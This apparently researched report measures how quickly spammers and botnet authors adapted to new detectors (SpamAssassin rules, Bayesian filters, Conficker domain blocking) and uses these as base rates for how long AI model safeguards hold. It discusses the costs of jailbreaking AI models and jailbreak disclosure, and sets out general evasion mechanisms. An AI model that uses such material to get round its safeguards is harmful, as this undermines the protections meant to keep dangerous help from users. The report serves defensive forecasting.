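# How Quickly Attackers Adapted to New Detectors, and What That Predicts for AI Safeguards

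## What counts as adaptation, and when the clock starts and stops

AI companies put safeguards on their models to stop them from giving dangerous help, such as with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and some users look for ways around the safeguards. Forecasters would like to know how long a new safeguard will hold. Quanta Magazine has described the contest as a game of cat and mouse in which developers seem to patch problems about as fast as they appear, which is a fair description but doesn't give a number. The makers of spam filters, antivirus software and other older defences have been in similar contests for decades, and forecasters could take a number from the dated records that some of those contests left. They would first have to decide what to count, because "it held for a year" can mean several different things.

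### Detectors, and why they go stale

A detector sorts activity into allowed and unwanted. Spam filters do this with email, and malware scanners do it with files. Many AI safeguards are also detectors. They use a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to put items into categories, to screen users' requests and the model's answers and block those it classifies as unwanted. Refusal training teaches the model itself to do much the same sorting and decline unwanted requests.

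A detector makes a false positive when it blocks something legitimate and a false negative when it lets something unwanted through. A stricter setting usually means fewer false negatives and more false positives, so owners adjust the setting as complaints come in. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on one of its leading models by about 85% to curb false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This matters for timing adaptation because a detector can start to miss more when its owner loosens it, even if attackers have done nothing.

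Detectors also get worse with age as new data drifts away from the examples they learned from, which engineers call concept drift. A filter that learned from one year's office email may make more mistakes on the next year's, even though nobody wrote the new email to fool it. Spammers, by contrast, change their messages in order to get past the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters unwanted items until they pass as innocent. It points out that methods for ordinary drift let the data change over time but assume the change doesn't depend on the classifier, an assumption that fails when there is an adversary. The adversary in the model alters a message only if the benefit of getting it through outweighs the drawbacks of altering it. A spammer, for example, will not disguise an advertisement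 so heavily that it stops selling anything. A detector may therefore keep working for years because evading it isn't worthwhile.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, gave three marks by which to tell this kind of drift from the ordinary kind:

- Only the malicious items change.
- The change depends on which detector is in place, since attackers probe it before they try to evade it.
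- The change aims at defeating that detector, and counts only if it makes the detector perform worse.

Adaptation is a change attackers make because a detector has begun to catch them. The third mark is a little too strict here, since attackers can adapt and fail. It is also hard for outsiders to tell why attackers made a change. Spammers rewrite their messages when a filter blocks them, but also when they have a new product to sell. In *Metrics Towards Measuring Cyber Agility*, Mireles, Ficke and colleagues (2019) proposed matching each move by one side with the earlier move by the other side against which it made the biggest improvement. They warned that such a match does not prove that one move caused the other. Most historical dates for adaptation are uncertain for the same reason.

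### Choosing the start and the stop

The adaptation lag is the time from a detector's deployment to a stated adaptation event. Even "deployment" has more than one reading. The clock could start at:

- **publication**, when a paper or patent first describes the method and attackers can begin to study it;
- **release**, when someone can first buy, download or run into the detector;
- **adoption by a large provider**, when the detector begins to cost many attackers money.

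There is more choice at the other end. The clock could stop at:

- **the first bypass**, meaning the first demonstration by anyone, including a friendly researcher, that evasion is possible;
- **the first use in the wild**, meaning evasion by real attackers;
- **widespread use**, for which one has to set a level, such as half of all attackers;
- **a set fall in detection**, for example from 98% of unwanted items caught to below 80%.

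An invented case shows how much it matters when the clock starts and stops. A university group publishes a new method of spam filtering on 1 March of year one. A company releases a filter that uses the method on 1 September, and a large email provider adopts the filter on 1 March of year two. On 6 September of year one, five days after the release, a researcher shows at a workshop that a test message can get through. The first spam gang gets through on 1 January of year two. By September of year three, half of all spam campaigns use some form of evasion, and in March of year four the share of spam that the filter catches drops below 80%.

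| Stop | Lag from publication | Lag from release | Lag from adoption by a large provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bypass | 6 months | 5 days | 6 months before the clock starts |
| First use in the wild | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months before the clock starts |
| Widespread use | 2½ years | 2 years | 18 months |
| Detection below 80% | 3 years | 2½ years | 2 years |

All twelve entries describe the same filter and the same spammers. Even so, someone could accurately cite five days to argue that filters fail at once, or three years to defend them.

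In real data, too, the measured lag depends on where the clock starts. The nearest well-measured parallel is the software vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured the time from the release of a software version to the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability. Other researchers start the clock at disclosure, and *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) collects several of their results. Householder and colleagues found that the median time to the publication of exploit code (code that uses the flaw) was 2 days and the mean was 91 days, because a minority of very late cases raised the mean far above the median. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had been exploiting for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so the lag for those 18 is negative if the clock starts at disclosure.

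Evidence from software flaws is enough to rule out treating the first bypass of a detector as the start of real abuse. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) keeps separate dates for the first public exploit code and the first public evidence of real attacks because the two are only loosely linked. Many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked, and many attacks use unpublished code. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reports that fewer than 6% of known flaws are ever exploited. That percentage probably doesn't carry over to detectors, because many flaws are in obscure products that nobody has much reason to attack, whereas a way round a popular spam filter has ready buyers.

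Dates of real use are also imperfect, because attackers don't announce them. Charrier and Weiner (whose work is also described in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*) put the average time from disclosure to exploitation at five days for flaws disclosed in 2023, and noted that first-exploitation dates are rarely public, or public only to the month or quarter. A recorded first use is the first one somebody noticed, so the true lag is equal to or shorter than the recorded lag.

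### Time, effort and success

Calendar time may be the wrong unit. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) compares security with the reliability of machines, which engineers measure by how long a part runs before it fails. A part wears out in use, but a computer system can go without a breach indefinitely if nobody attacks it, in which case its long record is little evidence of its strength. The paper proposes measuring the effort attackers spend before they succeed, including money, hours, skill and experience. Effort also includes work that never touches the target, such as practising on another copy of the system before release.

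Owners, however, want an answer in months. Littlewood and colleagues saw that this requires estimating both how much effort a breach needs and how fast attackers put in that effort. Suppose a safeguard takes 500 hours of skilled work to defeat. Ten people who each work ten hours a week and share what they learn would defeat it in five weeks. One hobbyist working two hours a week would need almost five years. The safeguard is the same in both cases, so a forecast in months depends mostly on the attackers.

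AI testers have begun to report effort directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using the group's toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block) that works on most harmful requests in a domain. For the weakest of four leading models, the estimated cost was $58 for one that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found none for the two strongest and estimated the cost at more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort of their own. Applying expertise produced ten times as many such jailbreaks on some models, so the dollar figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a determined expert would pay.

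Adaptation is also different from success. Mireles and colleagues separate the time until a party changes anything from the time until it makes a change that works. In their illustration, an attacker changes tactics on day 4, which makes the attack easier to detect, and again on day 6, which helps. The first interval is four days and the second is six. To measure both intervals for defenders, they replayed attacks recorded on decoy machines between 2013 and 2015 against 18 successive versions of Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for intrusions. An update that improved detection of a given attack took on average three times as long to arrive as an update of any kind. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the decoys only partly imitated real services and Snort caught just 8% of the attacks on an average day. The distinction also applies to attackers, and a historian who counts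 every new spam trick as a defeat for the filter will underestimate how long attackers took to succeed.

### Repairs and unfinished cases

The response time is how long a defender takes to repair a detector after a bypass becomes known. In the invented case, if the company fixes the workshop researcher's trick on 20 September, its response time is two weeks, and the spam gang that gets through in January is using a different trick. A short lag may do little harm if the response time is also short, but it could be serious if the response time is a year.

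There is little public evidence on response times for AI safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outsiders cannot see how quickly they do. They called for published time-to-fix figures for each model. The press sometimes reports fixes. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported that a new classifier blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases. By contrast, Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

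Mireles and colleagues also replayed attacks from three yearly hacking contests against versions of Snort. Updates that detected the attacks better came 49, 69 and 441 days later. They count from the attack, though, and Snort's developers may have learned of it later or never. An improvement can also come before the attack. One Snort version, released some 400 days before the second contest, detected that contest's attacks much better than earlier versions had. Mireles and colleagues suggest that the developers may have seen a demonstration and prepared for it. In that case, the first bypass would have led to a repair that made the later attacks easier to detect.

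The measured lag depends on whether a repaired detector counts as a new one. Mireles and colleagues treat every Snort release as a new generation, about one every eleven weeks. Counting each repaired version separately turns a long contest into many short lags, while counting the product as one detector throughout may yield a single lag of years. Either choice can be reasonable, but a comparison between spam filters and AI safeguards has to use the same one for both.

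A case is censored if the event had not happened when observation stopped, so that only a minimum lag is known. If nobody has bypassed a safeguard in the eight months since its release, its lag is at least eight months. FAR.AI's two unbroken models are censored cases measured in money, since the cost of breaking them is known only to exceed $14,000. Dropping censored cases, or recording the eight months as if the safeguard had fallen today, makes safeguards look weaker than they are. The effect can be large, as the two-day median for exploit code shows. Householder and colleagues looked at 75,807 vulnerabilities and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%, and the median describes only those. Code had not appeared for the rest, and for most of them it may never appear.

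Researchers handle the end of the data period in different ways. Mireles and colleagues enter an infinite time when no effective answer arrives before their data end, which claims too much, since an answer might have come a week later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* includes a vulnerability only if the data cover its whole follow-up period. That treats old and new cases alike but leaves out the newest ones, which people care about most in a forecast about AI.

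### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If real attackers got past 12 of 20 earlier spam filters within a year of release, the reference class is those 20 filters and the base rate is 60%. A forecaster would start near 60% for the next filter, then adjust for how it differs from the earlier ones.

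Any new safeguard belongs to many reference classes. A classifier that guards an AI model at the end of 2026 is a detector, a detector run by a large company, and an AI safeguard, and the past rate of adaptation will differ between these classes. Cases in a narrow class resemble the new safeguard more closely, but there are few of them, most are recent, and many are censored. A broad class has plenty of cases, but some have little in common with the new safeguard. Statistics alone doesn't settle which class to use. In any class, though, every lag must end at the same event, because averaging times to first bypass with times to a fall in detection doesn't produce a meaningful base rate.

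Four families of older detectors have records long enough to try:

- Spam filters separate unsolicited bulk email from the mail people want, and researchers can run dated archives of spam through filters of different ages.
- Botnets are networks of infected computers under an operator's remote control, and defenders try to cut them off by detecting and blocking the internet domain names through which the machines receive their orders.
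- Antivirus software scans files for malicious code, whose authors rework it when scanners begin to flag it.
- CAPTCHAs are the puzzles with which websites try to let people in and keep automated programs out.

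## Spam archives run through successive filters

A researcher can run a 2003 spam filter on 2006 spam to see how well it does, because dated copies of both have been kept. Old releases of SpamAssassin, a free filter that dates from 2001, are still available to download. By 2010 hundreds of thousands of organisations were using it, according to the Apache Software Foundation (2010), which runs the project. Bruce Guenter has been saving the spam sent to a set of trap addresses since 1998. A trap address belongs to no real person, so everything that arrives there is spam.

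### How SpamAssassin scores a message

SpamAssassin compares each message with several hundred rules. Each rule checks for one feature, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or an invalid date, and has a score. The filter adds up the scores of the matching rules and classifies the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5.0. Suppose a message matches three rules worth 2.8, 1.5 and 1.1 points, for a total of 5.4. The filter blocks it. If the spammer rewrites the message to avoid the third rule, the total falls to 4.3 and the message gets through.

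Most rules correspond to one technique for building spam, so the rules that match a message roughly describe how the spammer made it. The archive shows how common a technique was before and after its rule was released, so the release date is the starting point for measuring how quickly spammers adapted. But trap addresses record what spammers send, not what reaches people's inboxes. A technique can stay common in the archive for years while filters block nearly all the messages that use it.

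### Six releases and 2.2 million messages

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2,223,353 messages from Guenter's archive. They used only the rules that examine the message itself. SpamAssassin can also consult outside blacklists of known spam senders, but most old copies of those lists no longer exist.

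For each of six filter releases, Guerra and colleagues counted how many of the release's new rules matched an average message from each year. The count peaked around the year of release and then fell, except for the newest release, which had only just come out. They also identified which release matched the most rules in each message. Version 3.2.0, which they date to January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They concluded that spammers had quickly dropped the techniques that the new release detected.

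That would be a lag of under a year, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

- The archive itself changed between the two years. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, studied a longer run of the same archive and passed on Guenter's explanation for a spike in 2006. One trap had been taking in more and more spam, most of it duplicates, and Guenter shut it off after that year. Some of what made 2006 look peculiar may have been that one trap.
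- The release date is probably wrong. The news page of Apache SpamAssassin gives 2 May 2007, so spammers sent about a third of that year's spam before the finished version was out (although they could have read draft rules in the project's public code).
- Developers write rules for the spam they have already seen. A new release will fit last year's spam best even if no spammer ever looks at it.
- "Best match" is a comparison between releases. Version 3.2.0 could lose first place because 3.3.0, which came later and had rules for later spam, matched even more.

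The same experiment also measured detection, and the results suggest a slower contest. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them. The largest group, 41% of the archive, was old-fashioned spam that every release caught more than half the time. The early releases missed almost all of another group, which made up 36% of the archive. Version 3.1.0 caught 22% of that group, and version 3.2.0 caught almost all of it. Weighted by the size of all four groups, the detection rates imply that version 3.2.0 would have caught about 80% of the archive, compared with about 44% for the version before it.

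The messages in that 36% became the most common kind of spam around 2004, and SpamAssassin's developers took about three years to release a version that caught them, 3.2.0. Spammers were also slow to change. Three years after that release, these messages still made up almost half of all spam in the archive. A smaller group, 12% of the archive, looks more like adaptation. Those messages evaded every version before 3.3.0 and started to become more common in 2007, when 3.2.0 began catching the other kind.

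### Which techniques died out

In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied what became of individual spamming techniques. They ran one SpamAssassin release over a large archive of time-stamped spam and plotted how often each rule matched each month. They sorted the curves into three kinds. In *extinction*, use of a technique falls to zero or nearly zero during the study. In *co-existence*, spammers keep using a technique at a steady level although filters detect it. *Complex* curves swing up and down or mix the other two patterns.

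Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages collected between 2003 and 2007, and set their counts beside Pu and Webb's:

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 236 rules (48%) | 316 rules (51%) |
| Co-existence | 64 rules (13%) | 197 rules (31%) |
| Complex | 195 rules (39%) | 111 rules (18%) |

The two studies agree that about half the techniques died out, but some of that agreement may be luck. Pu and Webb never published the procedure they used to sort the curves, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own. Under their formula, a technique missing from the final month can't count as co-existing, however common it was before. Irwin and Friedman had only about 3,400 messages a month, against nearly 39,000 for Pu and Webb. At that size, a technique found in one in 3,000 messages has about a one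 in three chance of being absent from a given month by accident. Their extinct group also includes techniques that were hardly ever present. Irwin and Friedman warned that these differences severely limit the comparison.

Neither study measures time from a rule's release, so the percentages show how many techniques faded but little about how fast. Guerra and colleagues did compare each technique's share of spam before and after the release that first detected it. Most techniques became less common. Subject lines written entirely in capitals went from 13% of spam to 1%, and one kind of faulty message identifier went from 23% to 1%. Some techniques became more common, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which went from 1% to 5% and declined only after 2008, more than four years after the rule against them. These figures are averages over several years before and after each release,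 so even a large fall could have come a month or three years after the release.

### Did the rules cause the decline?

A technique becoming less common after a rule's release is only weak evidence that spammers were reacting to the rule. Developers tend to write a rule when a technique is near its peak, so its use would probably have declined anyway. A technique can also lose share because one big sender goes offline, as several did when the hosting company McColo was cut off in November 2008.

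The best-documented technique is the use of HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to disguise words that filters look for. Pu and Webb found that it declined slowly from the end of 2003 and credited the filters. Guerra and colleagues agreed, because the first SpamAssassin rules under the name "HTML obfuscate" appeared in version 3.0.0. But those rules can't have started the decline. Version 3.0.0 came out on 22 September 2004, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Partial Release History*, and Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, found that one of the main variants was already declining in 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004.

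Spammers could still have been reacting to other filters. An earlier SpamAssassin release, in September 2003, had improved the way the program reads HTML, and large email providers were working on the same problem. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes a case at Microsoft's Hotmail. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used one easily recognised way of encoding letters. Hotmail and others began to detect it, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, a related trick that spammers could vary in many ways rose from 7% to 15%. This is better evidence of cause and effect than anything from SpamAssassin, because only the trick that was easy to detect declined. If spammers were reacting to somebody else's filter, the date of a SpamAssassin rule can be the wrong point from which to measure how quickly they adapted.

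### How long rules stayed in the filter

Guerra and colleagues list how many rules each release kept from the one before, which gives another way to estimate how long a rule was useful. Of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release, 308 were still there in the next release they studied, nine months later by their dates. If the surviving rules disappear at a constant rate, the half-life is the number of months multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the logarithm of the ratio of old rules to kept rules:

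9 × 0.693 ÷ ln(655 ÷ 308) = 8.3 months

That is a loss of about 8% of the remaining rules each month. The other pairs of releases work the same way.

Guerra and colleagues date most of the releases some months too early. For example, they date version 2.64 to July 2003, but Chan (2004), in *SpamAssassin 2.64 is released!*, reported its release in August 2004. That version was mainly a security fix to an existing series, so it is more accurate to date its rules from the start of the series, version 2.60, on 23 September 2003. The last two columns use that date and the project's own dates for the 3.x releases.

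| Releases compared | Rules kept | Months (Guerra and colleagues) | Half-life in months | Months (project dates) | Half-life in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 to 2.64 | 308 of 655 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 2.64 to 3.0.0 | 276 of 591 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 3.0.0 to 3.1.0 | 341 of 463 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 27 |
| 3.1.0 to 3.2.0 | 269 of 500 | 19 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| 3.2.0 to 3.3.0 | 383 of 636 | 29 | 40 | 33 | 45 |

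The corrections are small except in the last row. (Dating version 2.64 literally to August 2004 would be much worse, giving a second half-life of about six weeks, because version 3.0.0 followed so soon.) Chaining all five intervals gives an overall half-life of about 19 months on the first set of dates and 21 on the second. But the rate clearly wasn't constant, as the individual half-lives differ by a factor of four or five.

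Developers removed rules for many reasons, so the figures are weak evidence that spammers made half of all rules obsolete within two years, or that adaptation slowed down after 2004. SpamAssassin's change log for November 2003 records the removal of one rule because it caught legitimate mail and two better versions of it existed. In June 2003 Findlay (2003) announced that the next version would drop a whole class of rules because spammers could forge the features they looked for. Another rule, which looked for dates in the far future, broke without any action by spammers. On 1 January 2010 the current date began to match the rule, which then added up to 3.6 points to most legitimate mail.

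There are also errors in the other direction, because a rule that matches almost nothing may stay in the filter for years if nobody deletes it. The counts are uncertain too. Irwin and Friedman found that 383 of 795 tests survived from the 3.1 series to the 3.2 series, while Guerra and colleagues found that 269 of 500 did. These counts give half-lives of about 19 and 22 months. Rules can disappear only when there is a new release, so the half-life also depends on how often the volunteers published one. It mostly reflects how the project maintained its rules and is only loosely related to what spammers did.

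### Slow spammers and fast ones

Tracking one rule closely avoids some of these problems. SpamAssassin's developers worried that publishing their rules helped spammers. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), Justin Mason, who started the project, looked for evidence of this. He picked a rule that matched a pattern in how some spam software put messages together. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail. The rule went into the public code on 16 May 2004 and into a full release that September.

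The rule's matches stayed about level for four months after its code was published in late May, though they should have dropped if spammers were reading it. They declined a little after the release, but very slowly, and in May 2005 the rule was still catching a good portion of spam. So most of the spammers who used this pattern hadn't reacted by then. For any endpoint that requires them to abandon the pattern, the case is censored at a year from publication and eight months from release. Mason thought that many of them used pirated software they couldn't update, or simply didn't care about SpamAssassin. Mason chose this rule to illustrate that some very successful rules last a long time, so it isn't a random sample.

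Terry Sullivan came to a similar view from a broader sample. In the Anti-Spam Research Group's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), Sullivan reported on about 2,500 spam messages collected over two and a half years, and wrote that spam does change "but *very* slowly", with occasional bursts. According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan reduced the SpamAssassin results for these messages to two underlying dimensions. One that didn't change over time accounted for 70% of the information in the data, and one that did change accounted for 16%. The messages all came from one person's mail, Thomas Juntunen's, but Sullivan's group had also found that everyone gets roughly the same spam. A more serious weakness is that Sullivan measured change using SpamAssassin's rules, which can't detect a new trick until someone writes a rule for it.

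Spammers could also move quickly when there was an easy gain. SpamAssassin 2.50 came out on 20 February 2003 (Mason, 2003, *SpamAssassin 2.50 released!*). Some of its rules subtracted points from messages that had features typical of legitimate mail. In a few cases they subtracted more than six points, which is more than the whole threshold for spam. A bug report, SpamAssassin's *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003), warned that this would be "a very tempting way" for spammers to get through. Judging by its number, the report was filed before 25 March. On 6 May, the SpamAssassin change log (2003) recorded that spammers had been targeting these rules.

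The lag from release to recorded use in the wild was therefore 75 days, and the true lag was probably shorter. *SpamAssassin 2.54* (2003), an article on the Linux news site LWN, confirms that this was real spam. It describes a "curious flood" of messages with forged signs of ordinary mail programs. The developers weakened or removed the rules in a new version on 12 May, according to SpamAssassin's release announcements. Their response took six days counting from the change log entry, or at least seven weeks counting from the warning.

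Spammers adapted even faster at Hotmail. Goodman and colleagues wrote that certain techniques worked well on years of old mail, but that "within a week of deployment, spammers have already adapted." They don't name the techniques or say how much detection fell, so this is an account from well-placed insiders, not a measurement. The account is believable because spammers could open their own Hotmail accounts and send test messages until they learned how to beat the filter. Goodman and colleagues also found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

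Yet when they tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. They weren't sure whether spam was getting harder to filter or spammers were just rotating through the same tricks. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, likewise found that the filter's effectiveness had not changed substantially in two years, as spam and the filter both evolved. Detection rates can therefore stay flat for years even when attackers adapt a lot, provided the defenders keep up.

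*Spamcraft* (Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, 2009) helps explain how spam could look both static and changeable. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a large spam botnet, and collected its instructions between November 2007 and November 2008. The infected machines filled in templates with random words from long lists, so individual messages differed even when the spammers did nothing. The templates changed much less. Nearly half of the campaigns used a single template throughout, and the pharmaceutical campaign used only ten different message bodies in 241 days. Nine very small mailings looked to the researchers like tests of whether messages would get past filters. A filter that recognised the template could have worked for months, even though one that looked for exact copies would have faced new spam every second.

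### The response to Bayesian filters

A Bayesian filter learns from mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. It counts how often each word appears in each group and combines those counts into a probability that a new message is spam. Microsoft researchers started work on such filters in 1997. Goodman and colleagues recall that the first ones Microsoft shipped learned from the mail of 20 users and then went many months without an update, because spam was relatively static. Words like "free" and "money" remained good indicators for a long time.

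The method became popular after the programmer Paul Graham published an essay, *A Plan for Spam*, in August 2002. SpamAssassin added a version of it in February 2003. Spammers responded in roughly three steps:

- **Disguised words.** Guerra and colleagues cite earlier work by Tom Fawcett which found that spammers began in 2002 to disguise words in order to defeat Bayesian filters.
- **Added innocent words.** Spammers padded messages with harmless text, often invisible to the reader. SpamAssassin's developers had noticed by 23 September 2003, when version 2.60 began to look for invisible text.
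- **Copied prose.** By 5 April 2004 some well-known spam had replaced random dictionary words with passages from recent news stories, as Vierling (2004) told a mailing list for network operators.

Invisible text thus appeared at most 13 months after Graham's essay, at most seven months after SpamAssassin's first Bayesian release, and about six years after Microsoft began its research. These intervals measure how quickly spammers adapted only if they were reacting to Bayesian filters in particular. But disguised words also get past a simple list of banned words, and some of the disguises from 2002 may be older than the essay.

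These tricks did not defeat the filters. In late 2004 Graham-Cumming still listed adaptive Bayesian filtering among the most effective methods, alongside blacklists and two others. About 80% of the Sophos spam contained trickery, but the share without any was growing, and Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot. Invisible text remained popular with spammers until at least April 2004, seven months after SpamAssassin began to look for it. Defenders also cut their response time. By 2007 more than 100,000 volunteers were each labelling one message a day for Hotmail, and Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch in about an hour.

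### Image spam

Spammers could also avoid word-based filters by putting the advertisement in a picture. The *Kaspersky Security Bulletin 2006* dates the first tests of pictures that varied from message to message to 2003 and 2004. Few spammers adopted them then, because generating the images took too much computing power. In 2005 they relied on sending each mailing so fast that it was over before filters could react. By 2006 most filters had become faster, and spammers went back to images. The technique was already two or three years old by then, so counting from its invention would not measure how quickly spammers adapted to the faster filters.

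According to Goodman and colleagues, spammers first linked to images stored on the web, and many email providers blocked those images. Spammers then placed the images inside the message. Providers learned to recognise identical images, and spammers responded by making each copy slightly different. Goodman and colleagues don't date these moves, but Kaspersky's analysts tracked a later variant that used animated images. They saw the first mass mailings in late August 2006. The mailings peaked in September and October and began to fall sharply in late November, about three months after they started.

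It is less clear how well image spam evaded the filters. *The Spammers Strike Back* (Seltzer, November 2006) reported that much more spam was getting through systems that had been fairly reliable, and quoted a figure from the email company Postini that spam volume had risen 59% in two months. A rise in volume would put more spam in inboxes even if filters worked as well as before, so that figure isn't evidence of evasion. Kaspersky, which sold filters, called the varied images extremely difficult to detect, but said that filter makers and large email providers had quickly developed ways to catch them. It said that by the end of the year spammers had distorted the images until people could hardly read them. It considered only the animated images a "not overly complex" problem. In *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), a Microsoft spam analyst remembered image spam as the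 first major campaign that evaded filters well, and added that most filters had since adapted. In Guenter's archive, Wang and colleagues found image attachments in less than 5% of spam in every year, including 2006. Either the archive's traps missed most of the image spam or there was less of it than people remember.

Image spam had largely ended by late 2007, at least on Storm. Only one of the 94 types of campaign that Kreibich and colleagues identified there used images. It was active for 47 days, and its operators didn't vary the image between messages.

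### Spam since 2010

Wang and colleagues extended the record to 2013 with 5.5 million messages. A topic they labelled "business news" was the leading one until 2004, after which the leading topic changed more and more often. They concluded that spammers had become more capricious. The changes in topic may have little to do with filters, since a spammer who switches from software to pills may just have found a better-paying customer. They also found that links to legitimate websites had become common in spam, which they interpreted as an attempt to get past filters that check links.

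No one appears to have repeated Guerra and colleagues' experiment on spam from 2025 or 2026, so the best estimates of how fast spam changes are more than a decade old. Repeating it would also be harder now. SpamAssassin is still in use, and version 4.0.2 came out on 30 August 2025, but the project distributes new rules between releases through a separate update service. Release dates therefore no longer show when spammers first encountered a rule, and a researcher would need dated copies of the updates.

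## Chronologies of botnets and the blocking of their domain names

Spam archives mix the work of thousands of senders, so it is hard to tell who was reacting to which filter. A botnet usually has one set of operators, and every infected machine carries a copy of their program. When the operators change the program, researchers can take the new version apart and work out what the change is for. For a few botnets, this work has produced a record accurate to the day.

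### How a DGA works, and how defenders respond

An infected machine has to contact its operators' server to receive commands. If its program contains a fixed address, defenders can find that address and get it shut down. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) avoids this by turning a shared input, often the date, into a list of domain names. All the infected machines generate the same list on the same day, and the operators can generate it in advance, register one of the names and connect it to a server. The machines try one name after another until that server responds.

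Defenders have three main responses:

- **Predicting the names.** Researchers recover the algorithm from a copy of the malware and run it forward. They then register the names first, or ask the registries to block them. (A registry runs a top-level domain, such as .com or .cn.) Researchers who connect the names to their own server, called a sinkhole, can also count the machines that contact it.
- **Spotting failed lookups.** The operators register only a few names, so infected machines keep asking for names that don't exist. A detector can look for groups of machines that fail on similar names, even if nobody has analysed the malware.
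- **Classifying single names.** A machine-learning model judges each name by its letters, having learned from ordinary names and names that known DGAs produced. It can act on a single lookup, but it sometimes blocks a legitimate name that looks strange.

Attackers can't disguise a domain name that defenders have correctly predicted, so they have to change the algorithm that generates the names, produce more names than defenders can handle, or find another channel. Conficker's developers did all three within four months.

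### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008, but many people hadn't installed the fix. The first version, A, appeared on 21 November. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran showed in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that it generated 250 domain names a day across five top-level domains and went through them every three hours. Version B generated a different 250 names across eight top-level domains. Both versions accepted new code only if it carried the digital signature of the worm's creators, so a researcher who registered one of the names could count the infected machines but not control them.

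*Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009) reported that individual researchers began registering the names in November. By late January one firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). On 28 January the firm asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, for help. Registries, researchers and law enforcement met in Atlanta on 3 February, and the registries agreed to block the names. When Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February, its members had already registered every Conficker name for the next ten days.

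| Date | Event | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2008 | Version A starts trying its 250 names a day | −78 |
| 1 January 2009 | Version B starts trying a different 250 | −42 |
| 3 February | Registries agree to block the names | −9 |
| 12 February | Microsoft announces the coalition | 0 |
| 16 February | Version B++ appears, with a way to receive updates that doesn't need domain names | 4 |
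| 4 March | Version C begins to spread | 20 |
| 10 and 17 March | Defenders miss two names, and more machines update to version C | 26 and 33 |
| 1 April | Version C starts using a list of 50,000 names a day | 48 |
| 7 April | Version E spreads directly between infected machines | 54 |

The sources disagree about some of these dates, partly because they name the versions differently. SRI International, the research institute where Porras worked, called the February version B++ and the March version C, while Microsoft called them C and D. Piscitello conflates the two versions by dating "Conficker.C" to 20 February and then describing the list of 50,000 names, though he acknowledges in a footnote that the labels become confusing. B++ must have appeared before 20 February, because SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) records a description of it on 18 February.

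The best date for the Conficker version with 50,000 domain names is 4 March. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* gives that as the day of discovery, and SRI's *Conficker C Analysis* (2009) estimates that the version began to spread at about 6 p.m. Pacific time that day. Coalition members found it on their decoy machines two days later. The fullest history is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which was commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. It dates the version to late February in its text but to 4 March in its table. In some places it also gives the number of top-level domains as 116, while most sources give 110. Dates for version E range from 1 to 9 April.

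### How fast Conficker's authors adapted

The attackers made a first change four days after the announcement and a much larger one after 20 days. They probably had longer to prepare, because other people had been taking their domain names since November and a news article on 6 February described a plan to register names in advance. Version C spread 14 weeks after version A's first lookups, so the lag to that version was between three and 14 weeks, depending on when the attackers noticed the blocking.

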